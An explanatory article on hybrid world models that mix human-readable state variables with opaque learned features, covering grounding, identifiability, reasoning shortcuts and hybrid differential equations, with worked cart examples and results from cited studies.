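# Models that combine human-understandable state variables with opaque learned features

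## States, dynamics and learned features

A dynamic model predicts how a system changes over time, such as how a patient's blood glucose will respond to a meal or which way a robot arm will swing under a given torque. Engineers long wrote such models by hand, using quantities with names and units. Neural networks now learn many of them from data and represent the system with numbers that have no assigned meaning. A hybrid model contains both kinds of quantity. For example, it might describe a cart by its position in metres, its speed in metres per second, and a few learned numbers that improve the predictions.

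People build hybrid models to improve accuracy and to reduce the amount of data needed. They also build them for oversight, because when an AI system plans with a partly readable model, people can check the readable part before the system acts. How useful that check is depends on how the opaque features affect the model's predictions.

### State, dynamics and rollouts

The *state* of a system is a set of variables that summarizes its past well enough to predict its future. FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, a teaching page for control engineers, defines it in roughly those terms. For a cart that can roll towards a wall, position alone is not a state, because a cart at the two-metre mark could be parked or moving fast, and its future depends on which. Position and speed together are a state, at least on a uniform floor, because knowing the cart's earlier history as well doesn't help predict its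 future.

The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the current action. With s for the state, u for the action and t for the time step:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, such as a camera image, and it usually shows only part of the state. One photograph of the cart shows its position but not its velocity. A model has to combine several observations to estimate velocity, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*. In learned systems, the encoder is the component that turns a history of observations into a state.

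Applying the dynamics repeatedly, each time to the state just predicted, produces a *rollout*. Each predicted state carries its errors into the next step, so small errors can grow into large ones.

A *world model* is a dynamic model that an agent or its human overseers use to predict the consequences of actions. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) lists three properties that distinguish world models from other predictors: they take the action as an input, they support rollouts of many steps, and someone uses their predictions to make decisions. A world model need not reproduce the world in detail. For example, MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, reached superhuman strength at Go and chess with a model that never reconstructs the board.

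The definition doesn't specify what the state consists of. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes models whose states are vectors of learned numbers, tracked points in a scene, true-or-false facts, or physical variables such as poses, velocities, masses and friction coefficients. A hybrid model combines two or more of these kinds of state.

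### Splitting the state in two

Write the hybrid state as s = (c, z). The *interpretable variables* c have a meaning that people can state and check. The *opaque features* z are learned, and nobody has assigned them one. Each half has its own update rule, and each rule may read the other half:

cₜ₊₁ = F(cₜ, zₜ, uₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = G(cₜ, zₜ, uₜ)

The cart is small enough to work through by hand. Its interpretable variables are position x and speed v. Its opaque feature z is a single learned number that tracks how well the floor grips the wheels, though no label on it says so. During full braking, over a time step of length Δt, the rules are:

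vₜ₊₁ = vₜ − a(zₜ)·Δt

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ·Δt − ½·a(zₜ)·Δt²

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ

Here a(z) is the braking, in metres per second squared, that a neural network computes from z. The last line holds because the floor does not change during one short stop.

Now suppose the cart is travelling at 4 m/s towards an obstacle 3 m away, and the plan is to brake fully. A vehicle that slows at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). The nominal braking is 4 m/s², which gives 16/8 = 2 m and leaves a metre to spare. On a wet floor, z takes a different value, a(z) falls to 2 m/s², and the distance becomes 16/4 = 4 m, so the model predicts a crash.

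| Time after braking starts | Dry floor: position, speed | Wet floor: position, speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m, 4 m/s | 0 m, 4 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.88 m, 3 m/s | 0.94 m, 3.5 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.5 m, 2 m/s | 1.75 m, 3 m/s |
| 0.75 s | 1.88 m, 1 m/s | 2.44 m, 2.5 m/s |
| 1 s | 2 m, stopped | 3 m, hits the obstacle at 2 m/s |

The top row is the same for both floors. Someone who reads only position and speed sees the same starting point, the same brake command, and a predicted collision that the nominal figures rule out. From the wet column, they could calculate that the rollout implies braking of 2 m/s², but they could not tell why. Worn brake pads or a heavy load could produce the same column. So could a fault in the network, in which case the sensible response would be to repair the model rather than slow the cart.

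By the textbook definition, position and speed are not a complete state when floors vary, because two carts can have the same position and speed but move differently afterward. The feature z supplies the missing information. It is opaque because nobody included an interpretable variable for this information in c. An engineer who had thought of wet floors might have added a friction coefficient, which is on the roboticists' list.

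The feature also has to be inferred from evidence. In *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), a world model that adapts to scenes with unfamiliar physics, the agent first performs a series of trial actions, and an encoder condenses the results into a learned "physics descriptor". The trials have to involve contact, because actions without contact or motion reveal nothing about the hidden physics. Similarly, a cart that has just coasted onto a wet patch without braking has little evidence that the floor has changed. Its z may still hold the dry-floor value, and its position and speed do not reveal the error. The model then predicts a comfortable stop that will not happen.

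*Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models a simulated robot arm carrying a load of unknown mass, a setup much like the cart. The readable part is the position and velocity of seven joints, fourteen numbers in all. The opaque part is a "context" of four numbers, which an encoder infers from the last quarter of a second of motion and torque. The context changes the arm's inertia and potential energy in the equations of motion, and it stays fixed during each rollout, as z does on the cart.

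To test what the context contributes, the researchers took a moment when the arm was carrying 3 kg and kept the starting state and torques the same. They replaced only the four context numbers, which can't be seen in the joint positions and velocities, with their average from runs with a 0.1 kg load. The model had stayed close to the recorded path with its original context, but with the substitute, the predicted load drifted upwards as if it were lighter, and the error rose to 25.8 cm.

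Much of the variation in the context follows the load's mass, including for loads heavier than any in training. But the values for different masses partly overlap, because they also shift with the arm's motion, and the load's centre of mass left no visible pattern in them. Lee and colleagues used mass labels in training to pull together the contexts of similar loads, but never fitted the context's four numbers to a mass in kilograms. The finding that the context mostly reflects mass comes from later analysis of one simulated robot, and nothing in the model guarantees it.

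### Readable states and readable dynamics

A person may be able to read a state without being able to follow the rule that changes it. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues use this difference to sort learned models into three groups in *Making sense of sensory input* (2019) and again in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (2020). Their program, the Apperception Engine, searches for logical rules that explain a sequence of sensor readings.

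In many neural models, both the state and the dynamics are opaque. The state is a vector and the dynamics are network weights, so it is hard to tell what the system has learned. Other models have a readable state, such as a list of facts ("the door is open"), but use a neural network to compute the next state. A person can see which situation the model represents, but not why it predicts a change to another. An example would be a cart model that feeds position, speed and a "floor is wet" flag into a network. In the remaining models, both the state and the dynamics are readable. In the Apperception Engine, for example, the state is a set of facts and the dynamics are general rules, such as "any object that is on now will be off at the next step".

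So far, models have been fully readable only at a small scale. The sensor sequences in these experiments were shorter than 300 bits, and Evans and colleagues concede in a footnote that large learned programs are less readable, particularly when they contain many predicates that the machine invented. An invented predicate is a symbol, but it is no easier to check than z until somebody works out what it stands for. A large state is also hard to take in at once, even when every variable has a plain meaning. For example, *Marionette* (2026), a world model for a game in which a hunter fights a monster, has an explicit state of 276 numbers per frame, including joint positions and body orientations.

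The three groups leave out a fourth combination, an opaque state with simple dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, mention Koopman methods, which learn a representation in which the dynamics are simpler. In the simplest version, each step multiplies a vector of learned numbers by a fixed matrix, so the update rule is easy to read even though nobody can say what the numbers represent.

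A hybrid model has no single place in this scheme, because the answer differs from one variable to the next. Once the braking is known, the cart's position follows a rule from school physics. The rule for its speed has a readable form (speed falls by braking times time) but contains an opaque function. The robot arm similarly follows the equations of classical mechanics, but networks with about 6.4 million parameters supply the inertia and potential energy. The interpretability of a hybrid therefore has to be judged variable by variable, by asking whether people can check what each one stands for and, separately, whether they can follow how it changes.

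Dividing the opaque part into components can help somewhat. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) notes that a single undifferentiated vector may predict well and still be difficult to inspect or intervene on, and describes models that give each object in a scene its own component. This narrows down where to look for information about an object, but the numbers inside its component still have to be interpreted.

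### Why people mix the two

Hand-written variables miss things, as the cart shows, and there is always more to include, such as grip, load, brake wear or a slope in the floor. According to Wang and colleagues, physical variables with explicit equations are precise and interpretable but scale poorly, while learned vectors make planning efficient but are hard to interpret. That loss of interpretability may seem acceptable for an agent that only needs to act well. *Marionette* describes control-oriented world models as having a state that serves the agent's policy and need not be exact or readable by a person.

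Good performance is weak evidence that the learned features model the world correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three world models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks such as CartPole, where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. They rolled each model's learned state forward under recorded actions and compared the result with the state its encoder inferred from what actually happened. None of the three solved its tasks by faithfully modelling the dynamics. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps, and models that learned from images captured velocity especially poorly.

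The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained to predict reward and choose actions, and planned with its learned dynamics alone. Performance dropped sharply on the image-based versions of CartPole and a pendulum task, because the removed parts had been compensating for a bad dynamics model. Finding this problem required access to the true simulator state and a special test, whereas an operator could notice a speed variable drifting away from the speedometer.

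Engineers were combining known and learned components, usually under the name *grey-box modelling*, well before anyone spoke of world models. A white-box model comes from first principles and knowledge of a system's internals, while a black-box model has a general structure that engineers fit to inputs and outputs without regard to the internals. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) defines grey-box models as having some components of each sort. In *Nonlinear System Identification*, Schoukens and Ljung (2019) describe a range of models from "snow-white" to "pit-black". The lightest grey is a physical model with a few unknown constants, such as a friction coefficient, to fit from data. They write that industry strongly prefers physical models but often cannot afford them, and that black-box models are cheap to build but give little insight.

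Neural networks entered this practice in the early 1990s. Psichogios and Ungar (1992), in *A hybrid neural network‐first principles approach to process modeling*, modelled a bioreactor with the equations they knew and used a network to estimate the parameters they could neither measure nor easily derive. Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch (2024), in *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies*, trace current hybrid modelling in chemical engineering to that work and give an example of the benefit of including known structure. If an output depends on three inputs and their interactions, a purely learned model needs at least eight experiments, one for each combination of high and low settings. If the modeller already knows the form of one input's effect, four are enough, and the model can also predict the output for untested values of that input.

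The saving depends on the knowledge being correct. Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that wrong equations bias the whole hybrid model, and Schoukens and Ljung add that flaws in a physical model can distort the physical constants fitted within it. For example, if a model omits a slope and its fitted "friction coefficient" absorbs the slope's effect, the coefficient no longer represents friction alone.

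The network in Psichogios and Ungar's bioreactor model was a black box, but its output represented a process parameter that a chemical engineer could name and question. The cart's z, by contrast, has no predefined meaning. Training pushes z to encode anything that improves the predictions, which can include information about position and speed that the interpretable variables were supposed to carry. Researchers call this problem leakage.

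## How a state variable is tied to something people can check

Leakage matters only if the interpretable variables have a definite meaning, and naming a variable does not give it one. An engineer can label the second slot of the cart's state "speed" in the code, but the label does not affect training. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. If the loss concerns only predicted camera images, many different values in that slot can give the same loss. The encoder could store half the speed there, and the component that draws the next image could double it. The images would be identical, but a monitor that reads the slot and is meant to stop the cart above 5 m/s would let it reach 10 m/s.

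*Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) points out that very different physical states can produce similar images, so a low pixel error is weak evidence that a model's state variables are correct.

*Grounding* a variable means tying it to what it is supposed to describe. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, give an exact condition for physical variables. Let f be the model's update rule, f_phys the true physics, and ν a mapping that converts the model's state s into physical quantities. The model is physically interpretable if such a mapping exists and, for every state,

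ν(f(s)) = f_phys(ν(s))

Stepping the model forward and then converting to metres per second must give the same answer as converting first and then applying the physics. The half-speed cart meets this condition with a ν that doubles the second slot. But the condition requires only that a mapping exist, and a monitor also needs the mapping itself. The usual solution is to train the model to store the speed itself in the slot, so no conversion is needed.

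The four principles are recommendations for building such models:

- Organize the learned state by function, for example with one branch for a car's own motion, one for its motion relative to other vehicles, and one for the remaining scenery.
- Make the variables respond to changes in the image as people would expect. Darkening a scene should leave the position variables alone, and shifting an object should shift its position variable to match.
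- Use every available kind of supervision, strong or weak.
- Generate predicted images in separate pieces with small networks, because software that proves properties of networks cannot cope with large ones.

Peper and colleagues tried these on Cart Pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a small spacecraft. Each of the first three reduced errors in the predicted physical states, although the second made little difference on Cart Pole. On Lunar Lander, splitting up the image generator removed 78% of the parameters but raised the image error from 0.19 to 0.31.

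### A label at every step

The most direct way to ground a variable is to supply its true value at every time step and add the squared difference between the predicted and true values to the loss. A slot meant to hold the speed then incurs a penalty on every training example if it holds half the speed instead. In the baseline model of Peper and colleagues, the state has 64 learned numbers, and only the first few have labels for physical quantities. This state is a hybrid in which only the labels distinguish the human-understandable variables c from the opaque features z.

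Some labels can be computed from existing ones with little extra work. In one test, the researchers labelled positions and angles but not velocities. They then computed approximate velocities from successive positions and used those as labels too, which improved predictions at every horizon.

Exact labels are easy to get from a simulator, which has the true state in memory, but much harder to get for a real car, where somebody has to install and calibrate a separate measuring system. These labels only determine what the encoder should output for the current image, so a separately learned update rule can still make the variable drift from its intended meaning over a long rollout.

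### Ranges instead of exact values

Many sensors report a value with a margin of error. A GPS receiver, for instance, may locate a car only to within a few metres. The Physically Interpretable World Model (PIWM) of Mao and colleagues learns from such imprecise labels and from equations with a known form but unknown constants.

The most accurate version of the encoder works in two stages. A vision network compresses the camera image into learned vectors, and a *quantization* step replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned vectors. This discards small variations in the image, such as visual noise. A second network then maps the result to physical variables such as position and angle. It is trained to predict the average of 50 values drawn from the range the sensor reported.

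The predictor is a set of textbook equations with between four and ten unknown constants. For Donkey Car, a small autonomous racing car, it is the "bicycle model", in which the heading θ changes according to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (v/L)·tan(φ)·Δt

where v is the speed, φ the steering angle and L the length of the car. The network learns L from data but cannot change the equation. The predictor receives two consecutive states, so that it can work out velocity.

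Training fits the vision network first, then the physical encoder, and finally the constants, freezing each component before moving to the next. As a result, if the equations predict badly, training can adjust the constant L but cannot improve the fit by changing what the position variable means.

Mao and colleagues also built a one-stage version, in which a single encoder outputs 64 numbers. A fixed few of these are physical variables, and the rest hold other visual detail that helps reconstruct the image. This version has a hybrid state, while the final state of the two-stage version is purely physical.

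For the experiments, the researchers made the uncertain labels from true states. At a noise level of 10%, a position that can vary over 10 m gets a range 1 m wide, whose centre is up to 0.5 m from the true position. They trained on 60,000 trajectories per task and measured encoding error, the squared difference between the physical variables and their labels. They also fed the model's reconstructed images to an existing controller and compared its actions with the correct ones.

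| Task and measure | Label noise | One-stage, continuous | Two-stage, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donkey Car, encoding error | 0% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | 10% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lunar Lander, encoding error | 0% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| | 10% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Donkey Car, action error | 0% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| | 10% | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Lunar Lander, correct actions | 0% | 93.0% | 91.5% |
| | 10% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
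| Cart Pole, correct actions | 0% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| | 10% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The purely physical state describes the physics more accurately, but the controller performs slightly better with the hybrid state, probably because it uses visual details that a handful of physical variables cannot capture. The gap in controller performance is small in these tasks, where a few numbers describe nearly everything that matters, but it could be larger on a busy street.

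The PIWM versions had lower errors over 30-step rollouts than purely learned sequence models and several earlier physics-based ones. On Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the learned constants also came close to the simulator's true values. This is good evidence of grounding, because a model with a scrambled position variable would be unlikely to learn the right pole mass. Donkey Car has no such check, because the bicycle model only approximates the car and nobody knows the true constants.

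Errors in the artificial labels are less harmful than those of many real sensors. They are equally likely to fall on either side of the true value, so they tend to cancel out over a large dataset. But if a GPS receiver always reads two metres too far east, a position variable trained on its output would have the same offset.

Like other grey-box models, PIWM needs equations that are roughly right. Adding a learned correction to them creates another problem because the correction can fit effects that the physical constants should account for.

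### A few labels per trajectory, plus rules

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels and far more prior knowledge. Its Concept-Grounded World Model (CGWM) plays grid games from images. In Two Rooms, the agent has to avoid lava, step on a button to open a door, and reach a goal in the other room. In Ice Slider, it slides in a chosen direction until a rock or the edge of the grid stops it, and it has to come to rest on the goal.

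The state consists entirely of concepts, one for each kind of thing in each cell, such as "there is lava in row 1, column 3". Two Rooms has 135 cells and six kinds of thing, so a state contains 810 concepts. A trajectory of 40 moves has more than 33,000 truth values. The only labels are three yes-or-no answers for the whole trajectory: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it ever stepped on lava, and whether the door ever opened.

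The encoder processes each cell's block of 8 × 8 pixels separately, using the same weights for every cell, and outputs a degree of truth between 0 and 1 for each concept. This design makes grounding easier because the researchers gave the model the cells' locations, so the encoder only has to identify what each block shows.

The predictor has no trainable parameters. It applies the rules of the game, which the researchers wrote in a temporal logic, with operators such as "next", "always" and "eventually". Arithmetic replaces the logical connectives so that gradients can pass through the rules during training: "not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes a·b, and "a or b" becomes a + b − a·b. Suppose the encoder gives 0.9 to "the agent is in column 2" and 0.2 to "there is a wall in column 3". After a move to the right, the predictor gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 to "the agent is in column 3". "The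 agent eventually reaches the goal" is computed as an "or" over all time steps.

Only the encoder learns, from a loss with four terms:

L = L_spec + L_cons + L_pred + λ·L_H

- The specification loss L_spec compares the computed truth of statements such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal" with the trajectory's labels. No other term uses labels.
- The constraint loss L_cons penalizes violations of rules that hold in every game, such as "there is exactly one agent" and "the agent is never inside a wall".
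- The prediction loss L_pred compares the state that the rules predict with the state that the encoder extracts from the next image.
- The entropy term L_H rewards values near 0.5, so that the encoder does not commit to wrong answers early on. Its weight λ falls to zero over the first half of training.

Together, these terms narrow down what each concept can mean. Only one thing in the picture moves left whenever the action is "left", so the prediction loss is lower when "agent" refers to that thing. Once the agent's location is known, a blocked move shows where a wall is.

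A model can satisfy a logical constraint without learning to recognize what the constraint describes. For example, one constraint is that if the agent is in column 2, moves right and is still in column 2 afterwards, then column 3 contains a wall. If a is the degree of truth of the "if" part (the *antecedent*) and b is that of the conclusion, the truth of the whole rule is 1 − a(1 − b). With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, that is 0.19, so the rule is badly violated. Training can fix this by raising b, which means recognizing the wall, or by lowering a. At these values, a small increase in b has exactly the same effect as an equal decrease in a. If a falls to zero everywhere, the encoder finds no agent in any image and the rule holds trivially.

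Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by blocking *gradients* in the antecedent. A gradient indicates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and training uses gradients to adjust the weights. With the antecedent blocked, this rule can affect only the wall concept. Without the blocking, the score for recognizing concepts in Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25, and without the entropy term it fell to 0.63.

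These are F1 scores, which equal 1 when a model finds every true fact and outputs no false ones. The researchers compared CGWM with two other models. LeWM, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested, is purely neural. This version keeps a separate vector for each cell. It has no named concepts, so the researchers used the true state at every step to train a *probe*, a simple linear readout, to recover the concepts from its vectors. NeSy-MM has a neural encoder and a rule-based predictor, and it received the same rules and labels as CGWM.

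| F1 score | CGWM | LeWM with probe | NeSy-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms, 3,200 training trajectories | | | |
| All concepts, current image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| All concepts, 40 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Agent and door only, 40 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Ice Slider, 50 training trajectories | | | |
| All concepts, current image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| All concepts, 20 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
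| Agent only, 20 steps ahead | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

In the LeWM column, step-by-step labels let the probe read the current image perfectly, but they don't stop the learned dynamics from predicting the agent's state less accurately over time. CGWM applies the game's actual rules, so a correct starting state stays correct indefinitely. Its advantage in long rollouts therefore comes mostly from having the right rules. The comparison with NeSy-MM is more informative because NeSy-MM had the same rules but grounded the concepts much less well.

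Prediction scores can overstate how well a state variable is grounded. In Ice Slider with 50 trajectories, NeSy-MM scored 0.20 for locating the agent in the current image but 0.41 after 20 predicted steps. Agents that start in many different cells slide to the same stopping place, so the rules partly correct a wrong starting point.

To plan, CGWM uses only the first image and searches for actions that make the statement "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as true as possible. It solved 96.3% of the full Two Rooms games and 88.4% when the researchers tripled the amount of lava. In a simpler version without lava, CGWM solved every game and LeWM solved 37.8%, although LeWM received a new image every five moves. In Ice Slider, with up to 20 moves allowed, CGWM solved 100% of the games and LeWM solved 69.1%. When the plan had to be as short as possible, CGWM solved 100% and LeWM solved 3.6%.

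In another variant, the door opened and closed on alternate steps and crushed an agent standing in it. After the researchers rewrote the transition rules without changing the encoder, CGWM solved 94.9% of the games. LeWM solved 7.2%, but it had never encountered such a door and had no rules that anyone could edit. People in charge of a system benefit from being able to change one readable rule without retraining.

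Andreoni and colleagues note that any plan CGWM finds is automatically safe, because under the rules lava ends the game before the agent can reach the goal. That guarantee depends on the encoder recognizing lava.

CGWM's state is fully symbolic, so it is not a hybrid model. It assumes complete rules, a deterministic game, and images that show everything relevant. The CGWM paper proposes a hybrid state as a next step, with learned continuous features for whatever the rules leave out. It uses a gradient-based planner partly so that the planner could handle both kinds of variable. Some models already keep a residual of learned features alongside their concepts, at the risk that the model relies on the residual for information the concepts should carry.

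### When every rule holds and the meaning is wrong

Real systems rarely come with complete rules. Andreoni and colleagues caution that weaker knowledge may introduce *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a model satisfies every rule and matches every label even though its concepts have the wrong meanings.

A simplified game has these rules: there is exactly one goal cell and one lava cell, neither moves, and the game ends when the agent steps on either. The only label records whether the game ended before time ran out. An encoder might swap the two concepts, outputting "goal" for lava and "lava" for the goal.

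| Event | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent steps on lava | "On lava", so the game ends: matches the label | "On goal", so the game ends: matches the label |
| Agent reaches the goal | "On goal", so the game ends: matches the label | "On lava", so the game ends: matches the label |
| Agent reaches neither | The game continues: matches the label | The game continues: matches the label |
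| Planner receives the instruction "reach the goal" | Agent reaches the goal | Agent walks into the lava |

Both encoders have the same loss, and a million more games would not distinguish them, because each new game fits both. The swapped encoder would also pass any test of whether it predicts the end of a game. With that encoder, the safety rule "never step on lava" would steer the agent away from the goal and do nothing to keep it off the lava.

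Better knowledge of the game removes the shortcut. The actual Two Rooms setup has separate labels for reaching the goal and stepping on lava. It also has six lava cells and a rule that there is only one goal, so an encoder that swapped the two would report six goals and break the rule in the first image. In the simplified game, a person could remove the shortcut by labelling a single picture. The general remedy is to check the concepts themselves against the world, at least on a sample, rather than relying on the outcomes they predict.

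A shortcut is harder to notice than a training failure. When Andreoni and colleagues ran Ice Slider with 3,200 trajectories and no entropy term, seven of ten runs satisfied the constraints, and all seven had perfect concepts. The other three got stuck with their constraints unsatisfied, which shows in the loss. A low loss was therefore a reliable sign of correct meanings in Ice Slider, but it would not be in the simplified game.

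### What data can settle

The underlying question is whether a quantity is *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the modelling assumptions together are compatible with only one value or meaning for it. If two possibilities lead to the same observations in every case, no learning method can choose between them, however much data it has. The swapped concepts are an example with true-or-false variables, and the half-speed cart is an example with numerical ones.

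Physical constants can also be impossible to determine from observed motion alone. In the Cart Pole equations, the strength of the push F and the masses of the pole and the cart, m_p and m_c, appear only in the ratios F/(m_p + m_c) and m_p/(m_p + m_c), so doubling the push and both masses leaves the motion unchanged. Someone who knows the strength of the push can work out the masses from the motion. Without it, they can work out only the ratio of the masses, and a "pole mass" that the model reports in kilograms is arbitrary.

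Identifiability also depends on the training data. In the bicycle model, the length L matters only when the car turns. If every training drive follows a straight road, the steering angle φ is zero, so tan(φ) is zero and any value of L fits equally well. The model would predict well on straight roads but could predict poorly on bends. Mao and colleagues mixed random actions with those of trained controllers to cover a wide range of states. They also assume identifiability, meaning that a sequence of images contains enough information to recover the variables.

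Weak labels can fix a state variable's meaning, even if they are imprecise, as long as they exclude the alternatives. For example, position readings that are off by half a metre can rule out an encoder that stores half the true position, at least when the cart is several metres from the origin, but they cannot rule out a constant offset smaller than the margin of error.

Opaque features have no labels to fix their scale or sign. The cart's z could be doubled or have its sign flipped, and a network a(z) adjusted to match would produce the same braking. Two training runs on the same data may therefore give z different scales, and a threshold chosen for one run would then be useless for the other.

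### Concepts that a system invents

In all these methods, people choose a meaning first and then train a variable to match it. Other models learn discrete variables with no predefined meaning, and researchers look for the meaning afterwards, often with probes. A more readable version of this, used in logic-based systems, is called *predicate invention*.

Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, built an agent that writes its own rules as it plays. After each move, it compares its predicted state with what happened. An unexpected change triggers a search for new rules that explain it, and a predicted change that fails to occur leads the agent to delete the rules responsible. The search fills in templates supplied by the user, such as

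P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Y), R(Y)

which means that P holds between X and Y if Q holds between them and Y has the property R. When no existing predicate fits, the system creates one and gives it a label such as p2 or p5.

The researchers tested it on Lava Crossing, a game on a 10 × 10 grid. After 23 steps, the agent had 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. It reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard neural reinforcement-learning method, first succeeded in episode 129. Afterwards, people could inspect the definitions and name them. The predicate p2 turned out to mean "moving". The agent used it in the rule for ordinary movement and in p5, "moving into lava", which triggers the rule for dying.

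The invented predicates here are easier to interpret than z because their definitions can be traced back to predicates that people supplied. But people can still give a predicate a broader name than its definition supports. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues call p5 "moving into lava" and elsewhere describe what the agent learned as a concept of "danger". Where lava is the only hazard, the two names cover the same moves. In a level with monsters, an operator who had read p5 as "danger" would expect warnings about the monsters and not get them. The researchers illustrate the match with human concepts using selected rules, but they do not measure it, for example by asking people to predict when a predicate will hold.

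Supplied concepts cover only what somebody thought to include, so if a game contains a hazard that is not on the list, CGWM has no variable for it. A system that invents concepts can add one if its base vocabulary is rich enough to define it. In Lava Crossing, people wrote that base vocabulary by hand, and the agent received "this cell is lava" as a fact. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues suggest learning the base predicates with neural networks in future work, but the learned predicates would need grounding like any other concept that an encoder extracts from an image.

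## Known equations with a learned correction

In medicine, biology and engineering, experts often have equations for how the variables change, but these equations are usually incomplete. The physics-based model of Mao and colleagues could learn the constants in its equations but not change their form. That is enough for a small racing car, but too rigid for a patient whose stress, sleep and hormones all affect the outcome. A *hybrid differential equation* keeps the experts' equations and uses a neural network to model what they leave out.

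A differential equation gives the rate at which a variable changes. The simplest numerical solver predicts the variable's next value by multiplying that rate by the length of the time step and adding the result to the current value, which gives an update rule like the cart's.

### Where the network can go

Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, write the main options as one set of equations with four switches. Here c, z and u are again the interpretable variables, the opaque features and the inputs from outside. The experts' equations are m, with constants β, and h, g and r are neural networks:

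dc/dt = q₁·m(c, u; β) + q₂·h(c, u, q₃·z)

dz/dt = g(z, u)

β = β₀ + q₄·r(z, u)

Each switch q is 0 or 1. With only q₁ on, the model consists of the experts' equations alone. Other settings give the network more to do:

| Option | Switches on | What the network supplies | Example for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-varying parameters | q₁, q₄ | Values for the constants | Braking strength that changes with the floor |
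| Additive correction | q₁, q₂ | An extra rate of change | Air drag added to the braking |
| Correction with latent states | q₁, q₂, q₃ | An extra rate that depends on hidden conditions | Loss of braking as unmeasured brake heat builds up |
| Fully learned rate | q₂ | The whole rate of change | A network that computes the change in speed |

Learning the entire rate of change discards the known equations but can keep the pattern of which variables affect which. Zou and colleagues store this pattern in dependency matrices of zeros and ones. A 1 in row i and column j allows the rate of variable i to depend on variable j. On a uniform floor, the row for the cart's speed would have a 0 in the position column, so the network that computes changes in speed would not receive position as an input. Without such a matrix, the model is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), and its dynamics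 are entirely opaque.

These hybrids are also commonly called *universal differential equations*. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) defines them as differential equations containing at least one function flexible enough to approximate any other. The solver for a universal differential equation follows the known equations exactly, whereas a physics-informed neural network outputs the solution itself, and its training only penalizes departures from the known equations.

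### Pharmacology beside a neural equation

The Latent Hybridisation Model (LHM) predicts how COVID-19 patients in intensive care respond to dexamethasone, a steroid that suppresses the immune system. Qian, Zame and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Expert ODEs into Neural ODEs*, gave it five interpretable variables: the early immune response, the later one, the amount of virus, and the drug's concentration in blood plasma and in the lungs. Pharmacologists had already written equations for these. With P for the concentration in plasma and L for that in the lungs, the drug follows

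dP/dt = −k₁·P

dL/dt = k₁·P − k₂·L

so it passes from the plasma to the lungs and then clears. Another equation lowers the early immune response in proportion to L.

Hospitals do not routinely measure these five variables, and much of what they do measure does not appear in the equations. LHM therefore adds opaque features z with their own neural equation, dz/dt = g(z, c, u). Another network computes the hospital's readings from c, z and the treatment. An encoder infers each patient's starting state from past readings, and the solver then solves both sets of equations forward in time.

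The neural equation uses the expert variables as inputs, but the opaque features z do not enter the expert equations and so cannot change how the immune response evolves. LHM therefore cannot represent an effect on the immune response that the pharmacologists left out. Qian and colleagues assume that the expert equations are correct and complete for their five variables, and leave the case where hidden factors influence those variables to future work.

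The evaluation of LHM used data from 2,097 patients in a Dutch database, with 27 physiological variables measured at irregular times. The models used 24 hours of readings to predict the next 24. The seven baselines include the expert equations alone and a neural ODE alone. The "residual" baseline trains a neural ODE on the expert model's errors, and the "ensemble" averages the predictions of the expert model and the neural ODE. The table gives the root-mean-square error on 1,000 test patients.

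| Model | 100 training patients | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert equations | 0.718 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.713 |
| Residual | 0.958 | 1.003 | 0.717 | 0.635 |
| Ensemble | 0.707 | 0.657 | 0.628 | 0.599 |
| Neural ODE | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| ODE²VAE | 0.674 | 0.666 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| GRU-ODE | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.623 | 0.601 |
| Time LSTM | 0.706 | 0.649 | 0.600 | 0.631 |
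| LHM | 0.633 | 0.605 | 0.529 | 0.511 |

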